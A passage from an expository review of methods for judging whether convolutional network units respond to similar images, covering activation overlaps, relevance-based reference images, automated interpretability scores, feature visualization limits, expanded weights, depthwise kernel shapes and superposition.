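$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\;\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the two averages. A common variant first averages each feature map over all positions, which leaves one number per image. This variant gives shifted copies of a filter their due, since the feature maps 0, 7, 0, 0 and 7, 0, 0, 0 have the same average. But it also makes a unit for dog snouts resemble a unit for dog ears, because most pictures that contain one contain the other. Over a dataset of dog portraits, where nearly every picture has both, the correlation between the same two units could be close to zero. A response correlation always belongs to a particular set of images.

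Another approach is to list the $k$ images that activate each unit most strongly, then divide the number of images on both lists by the number on at least one. With $k = 200$ and the 1.2 million training images of ImageNet, two unrelated units would share 0.03 images on average, so even a few shared images are good evidence of a connection. A low overlap is much weaker evidence that the units differ. If the same 5,000 dog pictures all activate both units almost equally, and the top 200 for each unit depend on tiny differences that are unrelated between the units, the lists share about eight images and the overlap is 0.02.

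Two units can also share top images while responding to different things. A unit for cars and a unit for roads, for example, will have many top images in common. Comparing where in each image they respond can separate them. For each image, one marks the positions where each unit's activation is above zero, then divides the number of positions marked for both units by the number marked for at least one. The car and the road occupy different positions, so the overlap is low. This measure counts a faint activation as much as the strongest one.

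Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, use a score that keeps the strengths. Each unit $q$ has a set $X_q$ of $k$ reference images. Write $z^q_m$ for the unit's feature map on image $x_m$ after ReLU, as one long vector. The similarity of units $q$ and $p$ is then

$$\rho_{qp} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(c_{qp} + c_{pq}\right), \qquad c_{qp} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x_m \in X_q} \frac{z^q_m \cdot z^p_m}{\|z^q_m\|\,\|z^p_m\|}$$

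The term $c_{qp}$ uses the reference images of $q$, and $c_{pq}$ uses those of $p$. The two values can differ a lot, and their average hides the difference. For example, a unit that detects round things may respond to every reference image of a clock unit, while the clock unit does not respond to most of the wheels and plates among the other unit's images.

Unrelated units also get a positive score, because activations are never negative after ReLU. If the values before ReLU were independent and Gaussian with mean zero, the expected cosine for a large feature map would be $1/\pi$, or about 0.32. A score of 0.3 may therefore mean that two units are unrelated.

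Achtibat and colleagues choose the reference images by relevance instead of activation. They pass the network's score for a class backwards through the layers, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. A unit's relevance for an image is the share that reaches it. For several units in the image classifier VGG-16, the most activating images suggested that the units respond to white strokes in general, whereas the most relevant images showed white strokes in written characters, some of which were watermarks.

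Achtibat and colleagues also used $\rho$ to group the units of one VGG-16 layer, and examined four units that all respond to buttons or keys. On a picture of a remote control, the four feature maps were partly similar. But two units with round buttons in their reference images contributed evidence for "remote control", while a unit for keyboard layouts contributed evidence against it. On a picture of a laptop, these contributions were nearly reversed. The fourth unit mattered little for either class but a lot for "typewriter keyboard".

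Achtibat and colleagues demonstrated this on a few pictures. They did not compare the four units' filters, so the example doesn't test the assumption. A unit's effect on the prediction also depends on the weights that later layers apply to its output. The example does show that a high activation score doesn't make units interchangeable, since merging these four as duplicates would remove a distinction that the network uses.

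### Scores that compare pictures

A person can compare two sets of top images by eye, but automating the comparison requires a measure of how similar two images are. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) tried three in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. The first compares the images' average colours, and the second checks only whether they have the same class label. The third, LPIPS, feeds both images to a trained network and adds up the weighted differences between their feature maps.

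They applied these measures to the top five images of a single unit to measure how consistent the unit is. They also tested whether LPIPS resembles human perception by using it to predict people's choices in an image-matching experiment on units of the network ResNet-50. For the earlier layers, LPIPS separated the pictures that people chose from those they rejected with an AUC of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Agreement was worse for later layers. So although LPIPS works tolerably for textures, it may be a poor way to tell whether two deep units respond to the same kind of object.

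Newer measures use a vision network to turn each image into a vector, called an embedding, and measure the similarity of two images by the cosine between their embeddings. To compare two units, one can, for example, average the embeddings of the images that activate each unit most and take the cosine between the two averages, or average the similarity over all pairs with one image from each unit.

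Both methods have trouble with polysemantic units. Suppose half of a unit's top images are cats, all with the embedding $(1, 0)$, and the other half are cars, all with the embedding $(0, 1)$. The average similarity over all pairs is 0.5 between this unit and a pure cat unit, but it is also 0.5 between this unit and an exact copy of itself, because half of the pairs match a cat with a car. Matching each image with its closest counterpart in the other set fixes this, because the copy then scores 1, while only half of the mixed unit's images have a match among the cat unit's.

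A further difficulty is that an embedding describes a whole picture, and the unit may respond to a small part of it. The nine patches in which Zeiler and Fergus eventually found background grass would probably get a low score from most embeddings. Lappe, Bognár and colleagues, in *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, have a remedy, which they developed for neurons in the visual cortex of macaques. They fit a weight vector $w$ that predicts a neuron's response from the features $a$ that a network computes for an image. They then define the similarity of two images as

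$$s(x_1, x_2) = \frac{(a_1 \odot w)\cdot(a_2 \odot w)}{\|a_1 \odot w\|\,\|a_2 \odot w\|}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Features with a weight of zero drop out, so two pictures count as similar if they share what matters to this neuron. This helped Lappe and colleagues find the body image that best explains why a neuron selective for bodies also responds to some object. It would be a bad choice for testing whether similar filters have similar images, because the filters would already be part of the measure of image similarity.

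### The Machine Interpretability Score

The best-validated measure of this kind comes from *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024). It automates an experiment in which people see two sets of images, one that activates a unit strongly and one that activates it weakly. They then see two new images and must decide which one also activates the unit strongly. If people usually get this right, the unit's activating images have something recognisable in common.

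In the automated version, an image-similarity model called DreamSim does the comparing. DreamSim takes the cosine between embeddings from several vision networks, which its developers fine-tuned on human judgements of which images look alike. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the sets of strongly and weakly activating images, $q^+$ and $q^-$ the two new images, and $s(q, E)$ the average similarity of $q$ to the images in $E$. The probability of a correct choice is

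$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\,\big[\,s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\,\big]\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The score is the average of $p$ over 20 such tasks. (Zimmermann and colleagues give $\alpha$ as 0.16. With cosines, that would limit $p$ to about 0.65, yet they report scores of 0.99, so they presumably divided by 0.16.)

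They compared the score with human answers for 767 units from nine models, with about 30 participants per unit. The correlation was 0.98 across model averages and 0.80 across individual units. Noise in the human answers limits the unit-level correlation to roughly 0.82, so 0.80 is close to the highest possible value. They had used 5% of the units to set $\alpha$, the only parameter they fitted.

Zimmermann and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which they predicted human performance before measuring it. In GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) and in ResNet-50, they picked the 42 highest-scoring and the 42 lowest-scoring units among those that nobody had tested. The high-scoring units averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the low-scoring units averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. In a new experiment with 236 participants, people did best on the high-scoring units, worse on randomly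 chosen ones and worst on the low-scoring units, as predicted. The researchers later scored more than 70 million units in 835 models, which would be impossible with human participants.

Each of these scores describes a single unit, so a unit for grass and a unit for clocks can both score 0.99 even though their images differ. The same test could compare two units, A and B, if the strongly and weakly activating sets came from A and the two new images came from B. If the model still chooses correctly, B's images resemble A's at least roughly.

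Units for poodles and for beagles would easily pass this test if their weakly activating images are mostly sky and furniture. In a stricter version, the two new images would be one top image from each unit, and DreamSim would have to pick the one that belongs with A's strongly activating set. A success rate near 50% would mean that DreamSim cannot tell the two units' images apart. One would also have to repeat the test with B's strongly activating set, and compare DreamSim's choices with people's, because the agreement of 0.80 is for judgements about the images of a single unit.

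### What the strongest responses leave out

Scores based on top images ignore a unit's responses to all other images. Suppose two units are shown 1,000 images. Ten images give both units an activation of 10. Another 200 give the first unit an activation of 5 and the second 0, a different 200 do the opposite, and the remaining 590 activate neither. A comparison of the units' top ten images would find them identical, but the correlation between their activations across all 1,000 images is −0.04. Whether the filters of these units "respond to similar images" therefore depends on whether moderate activations count.

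In real networks, filters with similar weights probably should respond to similar images. Klindt and colleagues made the matching task harder by choosing new images with less extreme activations, and their automated judge became less accurate. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi used BRODEN, a dataset of more than 60,000 images with labels for objects, parts, materials and colours, many of them pixel by pixel. For each concept, they looked for the unit in a layer of AlexNet whose strongest responses (its top 0.5% over the whole dataset) best covered the labelled pixels.

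In many images, the activations of even the best unit for "dog" did not overlap with the labelled dog, often because none of them reached the threshold. Fong and Vedaldi sorted the other dog images by overlap and picked one from each tenth of the range. The highlighted areas made sense only for images near the upper end, although the unit's most activating images make it look like a clean dog detector. A weighted combination of all units in the layer gave informative results for most of the range.

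They recommend that any method for explaining a unit also work on images that do not produce extreme activations. Comparisons of two units would also improve if they drew images from each tenth of each unit's activation range and compared them level by level.

Optimised images show even less of the range of images that activate a unit, because each run produces only one. In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues explain the problem with two kinds of cell in the visual cortex. A simple cell behaves much like a first-layer unit with a Gabor filter and ReLU. In one classical model, a complex cell pools the outputs of several simple cells whose preferred stripes are shifted relative to each other.

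A simple cell and a complex cell can have the same Gabor patch as their best stimulus. If the patch's stripes are shifted by a quarter of a cycle, the simple cell's response drops to about zero, but the model complex cell's response stays above 80% of its maximum at every shift. Someone who compares only the cells' best images will miss this difference and conclude that they do the same thing. Starting the optimiser from different random images helps only a little. For the model complex cell, four out of six runs ended at the same image.

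Cadena and colleagues optimise several images together for high activation, a natural appearance and a large distance between the two most similar images in the batch. They measure this distance in the activations of the preceding layer, and raise its weight in the objective as far as they can while keeping the average activation above 90% of the maximum.

For the 256 units of one layer in VGG-19, this increased the distance between the closest pair of images by a factor of 2 to 100. One unit in that layer responds to a dark grid on a brighter background, regardless of the background's colour or the lines' position. Another responds to circular shapes of many sizes and colours, but only in the lower half of its field of view. Units in a copy of the network with random weights were far less tolerant, so VGG-19 learned this tolerance. ResNet-50, trained on the same images, had hardly any units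 that respond to a pattern regardless of its position.

Optimising an image to maximise a whole feature map (channel visualization), instead of the activation at one position, produces a repeating texture that no longer shows whether the unit's response depends on where a pattern is. Cadena and colleagues did this for a VGG-19 unit selective for a circle with rays and got a field of oriented edges. Two units can therefore have similar channel visualizations but quite different preferences at a single position.

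### Do optimised images stand for photographs?

Even for a linear filter, the optimised image can contain little information about the weights. If pixels can take any value from 0 to 1, the activation is highest when every pixel with a positive weight is 1 and every pixel with a negative weight is 0, so the optimised image depends only on the signs of the weights. The filters $(1, 0.01)$ and $(0.01, 1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.02. Both respond most strongly to the image $(1, 1)$, with an activation of 1.01, and least to $(0, 0)$. On the image $(1, 0)$, however, their activations are 1 and 0.01.

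Suppose we know which images activate a unit most and least, and how strongly, but otherwise only that the unit belongs to some neural network. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) prove in *Don't trust your eyes* that no method of predicting the unit's activation on other images then has a better guarantee than always guessing the midpoint between the two known activations. For any unit, there is another with the same extremes that behaves very differently in between. This is a worst case, and trained units are evidently more predictable, since people can often tell which photographs will activate them. But that predictability must come from what training does to networks, because the extremes alone do not provide it.

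Geirhos and colleagues also checked how InceptionV1, an ordinary trained network, processes optimized images. They used images optimized for units in the last layer because each of those units stands for one class, so it is clear which photographs each image should resemble. If the optimized image for "cat" captures the features the network uses to recognize photographs of cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the earlier layers as those photographs do.

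The similarity score for each layer is the rank correlation between its activations for two inputs, scaled so that two photographs of the same class score 1 on average and two photographs of different classes score 0. In the first two thirds of the network, visualizations compared with photographs of their own class scored close to 0. The activations there for the "cat" visualization were about as similar to those for a photograph of a pizza as to those for a photograph of a cat. The scores rose only in the last third.

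Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images, which is somewhat broader than their evidence from one visualization method and the output units of one network. They acknowledge that some of the mismatch between how the network processes visualizations and natural images is harmless, since an optimised image may have unusual colours and textures and still contain the right objects. But the mismatch extends into layers whose units respond to parts of objects, where a good picture of a cat should be processed like a photograph of one. Two units with similar visualizations may therefore both respond to a kind of image that the network never encounters in practice, so their responses to photographs should be compared too. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter its visualizations while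 leaving its behaviour on ordinary images practically the same.

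## Filters in deeper layers, which read other units

One cannot read filters beyond the first layer as pictures, because their weights apply to the feature maps of earlier units instead of to pixels. A large positive weight on channel 217 means that the unit responds more strongly where unit 217 of the layer below is active, and unit 217 might detect fur, curves or the colour green. Printing a fourth-layer filter in Zeiler and Fergus's network as 384 grey grids would show each channel's weight at each position, but not what the channel detects.

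The cosine between two filters does not depend on what their input channels detect. Replacing every detector in the layer below with a different one would leave the cosine unchanged, even though both units would respond to different images than before.

### Different channels that detect nearly the same thing

The cosine only pairs weights on the same channel at the same position. A weight on channel 12 in one filter is never multiplied by a weight on channel 13 in the other, even if both channels detect fur.

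Suppose a layer has 20 channels that detect fur, each in its own way. Their activations have equal variances, and any two have a correlation of $r = 0.5$. One filter adds up $k = 10$ of these channels, and another filter adds up the other ten. The filters have no channel in common, so their cosine is 0. By the covariance formula for linear filters, however, their response correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r} = \frac{5}{5.5} \approx 0.91$$

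Summing ten channels averages out what is specific to each and leaves mostly what they share. The two units can therefore be activated by very similar images even though the channels they read are only moderately similar. If each unit read only one channel, their responses would have a correlation of 0.5.

Real networks have groups of channels with similar functions. InceptionV1, for example, has many units that distinguish black and white from colour. A later unit can read only some of them, and which ones it reads may depend almost entirely on the random initial weights.

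### Labels and factors for the weights

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares the weights of a network to a compiled computer program, in which the instructions are all there but the variables have no names. It describes three obstacles to reading the weights of hidden layers: the inputs and outputs have no obvious meaning, units whose interactions matter may be several layers apart, and there are too many weights to look at.

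To make up for the missing names, they label each channel with its feature visualization. A unit can then be studied by picking the input channels with the largest weights and showing each kernel next to an image of what its channel detects. Another method is to treat all the weights at one position of the filter as a combination of input channels and synthesise an image that activates this combination. Voss and colleagues did this for a unit in InceptionV1 that detects cars. The images showed windows at the upper positions and wheels at the lower ones, so the unit responds to windows above wheels. They warn that a single image per position fails when the weights there respond to several very different things.

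Labels let a person notice that two filters read different channels for the same purpose. But the labels are optimised images, so relying on them has the same problems as comparing units by such images.

Voss and colleagues reduce the number of weights with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a large table of numbers by combinations of a few patterns. In the simplest version, they reduce all the input channels of a filter to three factors and display these as red, green and blue. The resulting small colour picture of a deep filter shows that the weights have a regular spatial structure, but Voss and colleagues acknowledge that it reveals little about what the unit does, because the three colours have no meaning of their own.

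Factors are more informative for a group of related units. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine texture on one side of a boundary and a smooth area on the other. For six of them, two factors accounted for much of their weights from an earlier layer. One factor combines channels that respond to fine texture, and the other combines those that respond to smooth areas. One could therefore compare two of these detectors by how they weight each factor at each position, instead of channel by channel.

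This only works if the filters use the same channels in similar proportions. Two filters that read separate sets of fur channels would probably get separate factors, which would hide their similarity. Voss and colleagues point out that factorising each filter on its own gives each unit a different set of factors, which makes the units hard to relate to each other.

### Expanded weights

Another way to make channels comparable is to replace each channel by the weights that produce it. Let $v_i$ be the kernel with which a unit reads channel $i$, and let $w_{ij}$ be the kernel with which that channel reads channel $j$ one layer further back. If the layers were linear, the unit would read channel $j$ with the kernel

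$$e_j = \sum_i v_i * w_{ij}$$

where $*$ is convolution. Two 3 × 3 kernels combine into one of 5 × 5. Voss and colleagues call the result expanded weights. They usually compute it as a gradient through the network, after removing the nonlinear steps or replacing them with the closest linear ones.

Expanded weights can show what a set of inputs has in common. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to black and white in the centre of its field of view, and its strongest inputs are units that distinguish black and white from colour. Voss and colleagues expanded the weights back one more layer and found that these inputs together detect the absence of colour in the centre. They also used expanded weights to skip "bottleneck" layers, which compress many channels into a few to save computation. Units in such layers are often polysemantic, so the wider layer before them is easier to interpret.

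The method also partly solves the problem of near-duplicate channels. If two channels have identical incoming weights, a filter that reads only the first has a cosine of 0 with a filter that reads only the second, but the two filters' expanded weights are identical.

The algebra shows how far this goes. For a single position, let the rows of a matrix $W$ be the filters of the middle layer, and let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the filters of two units above it. The dot product of their expanded weights is

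$$(W^\top v_1)\cdot(W^\top v_2) = v_1^\top\, W W^\top v_2$$

This is the covariance formula with $S = WW^\top$, which would be the input covariance of the later filters if the earlier layer received white noise and had no ReLU. The cosine of expanded weights therefore accounts for the correlations that the middle layer creates, but not those already in its input. Voss and colleagues use expanded weights to explain individual units and do not test whether these weights predict the similarity of activating images.

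### When the contributions cancel

Expanded weights can also fail to show a strong influence. Voss and colleagues give the example of boundary detectors in InceptionV1, such as the unit mixed3b 345. These units respond to a boundary between fine texture and a smooth area, whichever side the texture is on, because they take input from high-low frequency detectors of both polarities, some with the texture on one side and some with it on the other.

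In a simplified version, let $L$ and $R$ be the amounts of fine texture on the left and on the right. One detector computes $\text{ReLU}(L-R)$ and another computes $\text{ReLU}(R-L)$. The boundary detector adds the two, which gives $|L-R|$. Expanding the weights means dropping ReLU, so the sum becomes $(L-R)+(R-L)=0$, even though the boundary detector responds whenever $L$ and $R$ differ.

| Texture on the left, right | $\text{ReLU}(L-R)$ | $\text{ReLU}(R-L)$ | Boundary detector | Expanded weights predict |
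|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The boundary detector depends on texture, but its expanded weights show no effect of texture. Texture on the left excites the unit if the right side is smooth and inhibits it if the right side has even more texture. These effects are equal and opposite, so they cancel in the expanded weights, which average over both situations.

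In the real network, the unit conv2d2 89 strongly influences the high-low frequency detectors that feed mixed3b 345, but this influence cancels out in the expanded weights that directly connect the two units. The complex Gabor detectors in the second layer should have the same problem, because they read pairs of first-layer filters with opposite weights.

This cancellation affects comparisons between units because the cosine divides by the lengths of the vectors. Real weights never cancel perfectly, so two boundary detectors will have small leftover expanded weights, and the cosine would measure the similarity of those leftovers rather than of the units. The original filters do not have this problem. In the simplified example, the boundary detector has a weight of 1 on each of the two detectors below it, and another boundary detector that reads the same two would have a similar filter.

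As alternatives, Voss and colleagues suggest computing the gradient for a particular image, finding the strongest influence that one unit can have on another, or collecting gradients over many images and sorting them into typical cases. For the boundary detector, the gradient with respect to $(L, R)$ is $(1,-1)$ when the left side has more texture and $(-1,1)$ when the right side does. But a gradient for a particular image depends on that image as well as on the weights, so comparing such gradients is not the same as comparing weights alone.

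### Pictures of deep units made from weights

One can continue the expansion down to the pixels and draw the result. Before convolutional networks became dominant, Lee and colleagues drew each second-layer unit by adding up the first-layer filters most strongly connected to it, each multiplied by its connection weight. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) compared these pictures with activation maximisation, an early form of feature visualisation that searches for the input of a fixed norm that produces the strongest response.

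They also worked out how the two methods are related. Suppose a second-layer unit has the response $h = v^\top s$, where $s = \text{sigmoid}(Wx)$ contains the outputs of the first layer. (The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.) The gradient with respect to the image is then

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x} = v^\top\, \text{diag}\big(s \odot (1-s)\big)\, W$$

where diag places the entries of a vector on the diagonal of a matrix. If no first-layer unit is near 0 or 1, the entries of $s \odot (1-s)$ are all similar, and the gradient points roughly along $v^\top W$. This is the weighted sum of first-layer filters. Activation maximisation follows the gradient step by step, so it starts out in about the same direction as the weight-based picture and departs from it as first-layer units saturate. In a network with ReLU, the corresponding entries are 1 for active units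 and 0 for inactive ones, which is why the gradient of the boundary detector changes from one image to the next.

Erhan and colleagues compared weighted sums of first-layer filters with activation maximisation for units in the second layer of a deep belief network, a type of network that learns without labels. They used 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images. For the weighted sums, they kept about 100 first-layer filters per unit. Many pictures from the two methods shared features, but the weighted sums seemed to contain only parts of the patterns from activation maximisation, which were also sharper.

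They had no objective measure and judged this by eye. Their networks were also fully connected, and the images were simple. On the small images, activation maximisation from nine random starting points mostly led to the same pattern, so a single picture is a reasonable summary of a unit. This did not hold for patches of 20 × 20 pixels. A weight-based picture is therefore likely to capture even less of a deep unit in a network for full-sized photographs, where a unit may respond to many different patterns.

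The first-layer filters of the network trained on natural patches did not look like the usual edge detectors, and Erhan and colleagues write that they might have dismissed the model for that reason. But activation maximisation for second-layer units produced Gabor-like patterns.

### The shape of a kernel and the channel it reads

A deep filter combines two kinds of information. Each kernel has a spatial shape, such as a blob or an edge, and the filter as a whole has a channel mixture, which determines how much each channel counts. In an ordinary convolutional layer, the same weights encode both. Depthwise-separable layers, which are common in newer convolutional networks, keep them apart. A depthwise step first applies one kernel to each channel, without mixing channels. A pointwise step then combines the results at each position. The output of unit $i$ is

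$$Y_i = \sum_j M_{ij}\,(K_j * X_j)$$

where $X_j$ is the $j$-th input channel, $K_j$ is its kernel and $M_{ij}$ is the mixing weight. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, give the numbers of weights. With $C$ input and output channels, an ordinary layer has $k^2C^2$ weights and a separable one has $k^2C + C^2$. For 384 channels and kernels of 7 × 7, that is about 7.2 million compared with 166,000.

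Ignoring any normalisation between the two steps, unit $i$ reads channel $j$ with the kernel $M_{ij}K_j$. All units in the layer therefore share the same kernel shape on a given channel. The cosine between the complete filters of units $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_j M_{aj}M_{bj}\|K_j\|^2}{\sqrt{\sum_j M_{aj}^2\|K_j\|^2\;\sum_j M_{bj}^2\|K_j\|^2}}$$

This formula depends only on the kernels' lengths, so replacing a blob kernel with an edge kernel of the same length would change the units' responses without changing any cosine in the layer.

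The depthwise kernels are remarkably uniform. In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) collected more than a million trained kernels for each of two sizes, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7. They subtracted the mean from each kernel and scaled it to length 1. Then they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, to describe each kernel by a single number between 0 and 1. Varying this number produced a spectrum of kernel shapes, in which they labelled the most common patterns by hand. They found ten patterns for 7 × 7 kernels, although they list eight main classes in their introduction. Most resemble a difference of Gaussians (a bright blob with a dark surround, or the reverse) or one of its derivatives. Others look like a cross.

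A 7 × 7 kernel counted as classified if it had a cosine of more than 0.7 with some shape in the spectrum. This included 97% of the kernels in ConvNeXtV2 Tiny, 95% in ConvNeXt Tiny, 81% in HorNet Tiny, 79% in MogaNet Small and 57% in ConvMixer. The threshold is fairly loose, since at a cosine of 0.7 the matching shape accounts for only 49% of the variation among a kernel's weights. The patterns are still unlikely to be an artefact of the autoencoder, because they are visible in random samples of kernels from every layer.

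Kernels from ordinary networks such as VGG and ResNet looked unstructured to Babaiee and colleagues, but the complete filters may still have structure. Voss and colleagues found regular spatial patterns in InceptionV1 after combining the channels with NMF. Examining one kernel at a time would miss these patterns.

In a follow-up, *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (2025), Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues reduced the spectrum to eight kernel shapes. They started from 50 evenly spaced shapes and repeatedly removed the one that mattered least to the accuracy of ConvNeXtV2 Tiny, then repeated the search around the ten best shapes. Next, they replaced every depthwise kernel in several trained networks with the closest of the eight shapes, scaled and offset to fit that kernel. They did not retrain the networks. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet.

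| Network | Kernels | Original | 8 selected shapes | 8 random shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2 Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0% | 76.7% | 0.10% |
| ConvNeXtV2 Huge | 49,632 | 86.3% | 82.8% | 0.09% |
| HorNet Small | 17,232 | 83.5% | 78.1% | 1.0% |

Kernel shape matters, because with random shapes two of the networks do no better than guessing among the 1,000 classes. But eight shapes are enough to keep most of the accuracy. With eight shapes, about 6,200 kernels in ConvNeXtV2 Huge share each shape on average.

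These depthwise kernels read different channels, so even kernels with similar weights can respond to unrelated images. A blob-shaped kernel slightly blurs its input, so it produces a blurred map of fur on a channel that detects fur and a blurred map of wheels on a channel that detects wheels. The two kernels may have the same 49 weights, but their complete filters, which include zeros for all the channels they do not read, have a cosine of 0. A report that two depthwise filters are similar therefore has to specify whether it compares the 49 weights or the complete filters.

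An experiment by Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2024) in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* also suggests that a unit's function depends mostly on its channels. They trained ConvNeXt Tiny on the man-made objects in ImageNet, copied its depthwise kernels into a new network, and trained only the new network's other weights on the natural objects. Accuracy was 86.9%, the same as for a network trained entirely on natural objects. When they shuffled the copied kernels at random across layers, accuracy was still 86.2%. A kernel from one layer could thus work for an unrelated unit in another, as long as training could adapt the channel mixture.

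Babaiee and colleagues conclude that deep filters are general and not specialised for particular classes. Their evidence for depthwise networks concerns kernels, so it is compatible with highly specialised units. When they transferred the complete filters of ResNet-50, which include the channel mixture, the network kept 92.5% of its accuracy, and smaller ResNets kept less. (The comparison is imperfect, because the architectures differ in other ways too.)

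Lindeberg and colleagues later showed that simple mathematical filters, namely a Gaussian blur and differences between neighbouring values of a blurred image, can replace the eight learned shapes. A reduced version of ConvNeXt with these filters was almost as accurate as one with learned kernels. The researchers regard a kernel's scale and offset as inessential because later weights and biases can compensate for them. This is true of the scale, but adding a constant to all 49 weights adds a multiple of the patch's sum to the response. That sum differs from patch to patch, so a fixed bias cannot generally cancel it. Two kernels that look the same once their means are subtracted may therefore respond differently.

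Kernel shapes can also be uninformative in ordinary networks. Voss and colleagues report that in networks that average each feature map over all positions at the end, the weights of the last few layers form horizontal bands. They call this weight banding and show it for eight units in one of the last layers of InceptionV1. In such a layer, most units would score as similar on a measure that mainly captures the spatial pattern of their weights, even if they detect different things.

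### More features than units

A weight can be ambiguous even when we know which images activate every input channel. For example, the polysemantic unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars, so a large weight on it may serve to detect either. The filter's other weights can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose channel 1 responds equally to cats and cars, channel 2 only to cars, and channel 3 only to cats. The filter $(1, -1, 0)$ subtracts the response to cars and so responds only to cats, as does the filter $(0, 0, 1)$, yet their cosine is 0. The filter $(1, 0, 0)$ has a cosine of 0.71 with $(1, -1, 0)$ but also responds to cars.

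A common explanation for polysemantic units is superposition. According to this hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has units by using a combination of units for each one. Most features are absent from most images, so two features that share a unit rarely interfere. A single unit then helps represent several unrelated features, and some features have no unit of their own.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for such features with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder approximates the activations $x$ of a layer at one image position as

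$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where each $d_i$ is a direction, meaning a fixed combination of units, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature. Training favours solutions in which only a few features are active at once. For the layer with the curve detectors, Gorton trained the autoencoder on one branch (a group of units with filters of the same size) and allowed eight times as many features as the branch has units.

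InceptionV1 has a well-studied family of neurons that detect curves at different angles, but some angles have no detector. Gorton presented artificial curves of many angles and radii, and found features that matched the known curve detectors as well as features that filled several of the gaps. The network therefore represents curves at some angles that no single unit detects. A later filter that depends on such a curve has to read it from several units at once, so no single weight would reveal the dependence.

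The autoencoder also split polysemantic units. For example, one unit responds to curves at two very different angles, and its three main features were a detector for each curve and one for both together. Gorton suspected that the combined feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features. The combined feature became weaker and the separate ones became stronger, which is consistent with this suspicion. Gorton presents these results as examples and does not claim to have measured how common they are. In a further experiment on all branches of the layer, no feature lay entirely on the branch with the curve detectors, so the original analysis probably missed some features.

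A filter for the double-curve unit might be roughly the sum of two single-curve filters. If those two are perpendicular and equally long, the double-curve filter has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. Some of its activating images would match one single-curve unit, and some would match the other. The weights and the images would then both be partly similar to those of each single-curve unit, but a single similarity score for either would not show that the double-curve unit has two separate functions.

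### Weights that reflect crowding

If features share units, the connections between those features share weights. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) distinguish real weights, which help the network perform its task, from interference weights, which arise only because features share units.

A small example shows how crowding produces such weights. Suppose a network stores five features in two units, as five arrows of length 1 that point in directions 72 degrees apart, and recovers each feature with a dot product. The other features add errors to each recovered feature, because the effective weight from one feature to another is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the others. These weights don't depend on what the features represent. A negative bias and ReLU can suppress most of the errors as long as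 few features are active at once.

Olah and colleagues trained a toy network to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and recover them. They then trained a second network from a different random start and compared the two networks' effective weights. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were independent of those in the other. In a more complex toy network with 128 features and 16 dimensions, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding small weights would not separate the two kinds.

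Independent interference would lower the cosine between filters with the same function. For example, two filters could have the same real weights, each with added interference that is perpendicular to those weights and to the other filter's interference. If interference makes up half of each filter's squared length, their cosine is 0.5. Interference weights still affect the responses. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that these weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network fail. The weights may matter less for ordinary photographs if the features involved rarely occur together.

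It is uncertain how much of this applies to convolutional filters. Olah and colleagues studied connections between features in toy networks, not filters of units in trained vision networks, and they ask readers to treat their note as preliminary and to have low confidence in all its claims. Voss and colleagues raised a related concern about InceptionV1, where they usually studied the largest weights. They suspected that the many small weights they ignored might also be important, especially for polysemantic units.

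### Evidence from language models

The most systematic test of inferring a unit's function from its weights comes from language models. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called WeightLens. It works on transcoders, which imitate one layer of a language model using a much larger number of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

For each feature, WeightLens uses the weights to find tokens with unusually strong connections to it. It also finds features in earlier layers that connect strongly to this feature and adds the tokens that describe those earlier features, much as Voss and colleagues label a channel with what it detects. Finally, it runs the candidate tokens through the model and keeps only those that activate the feature.

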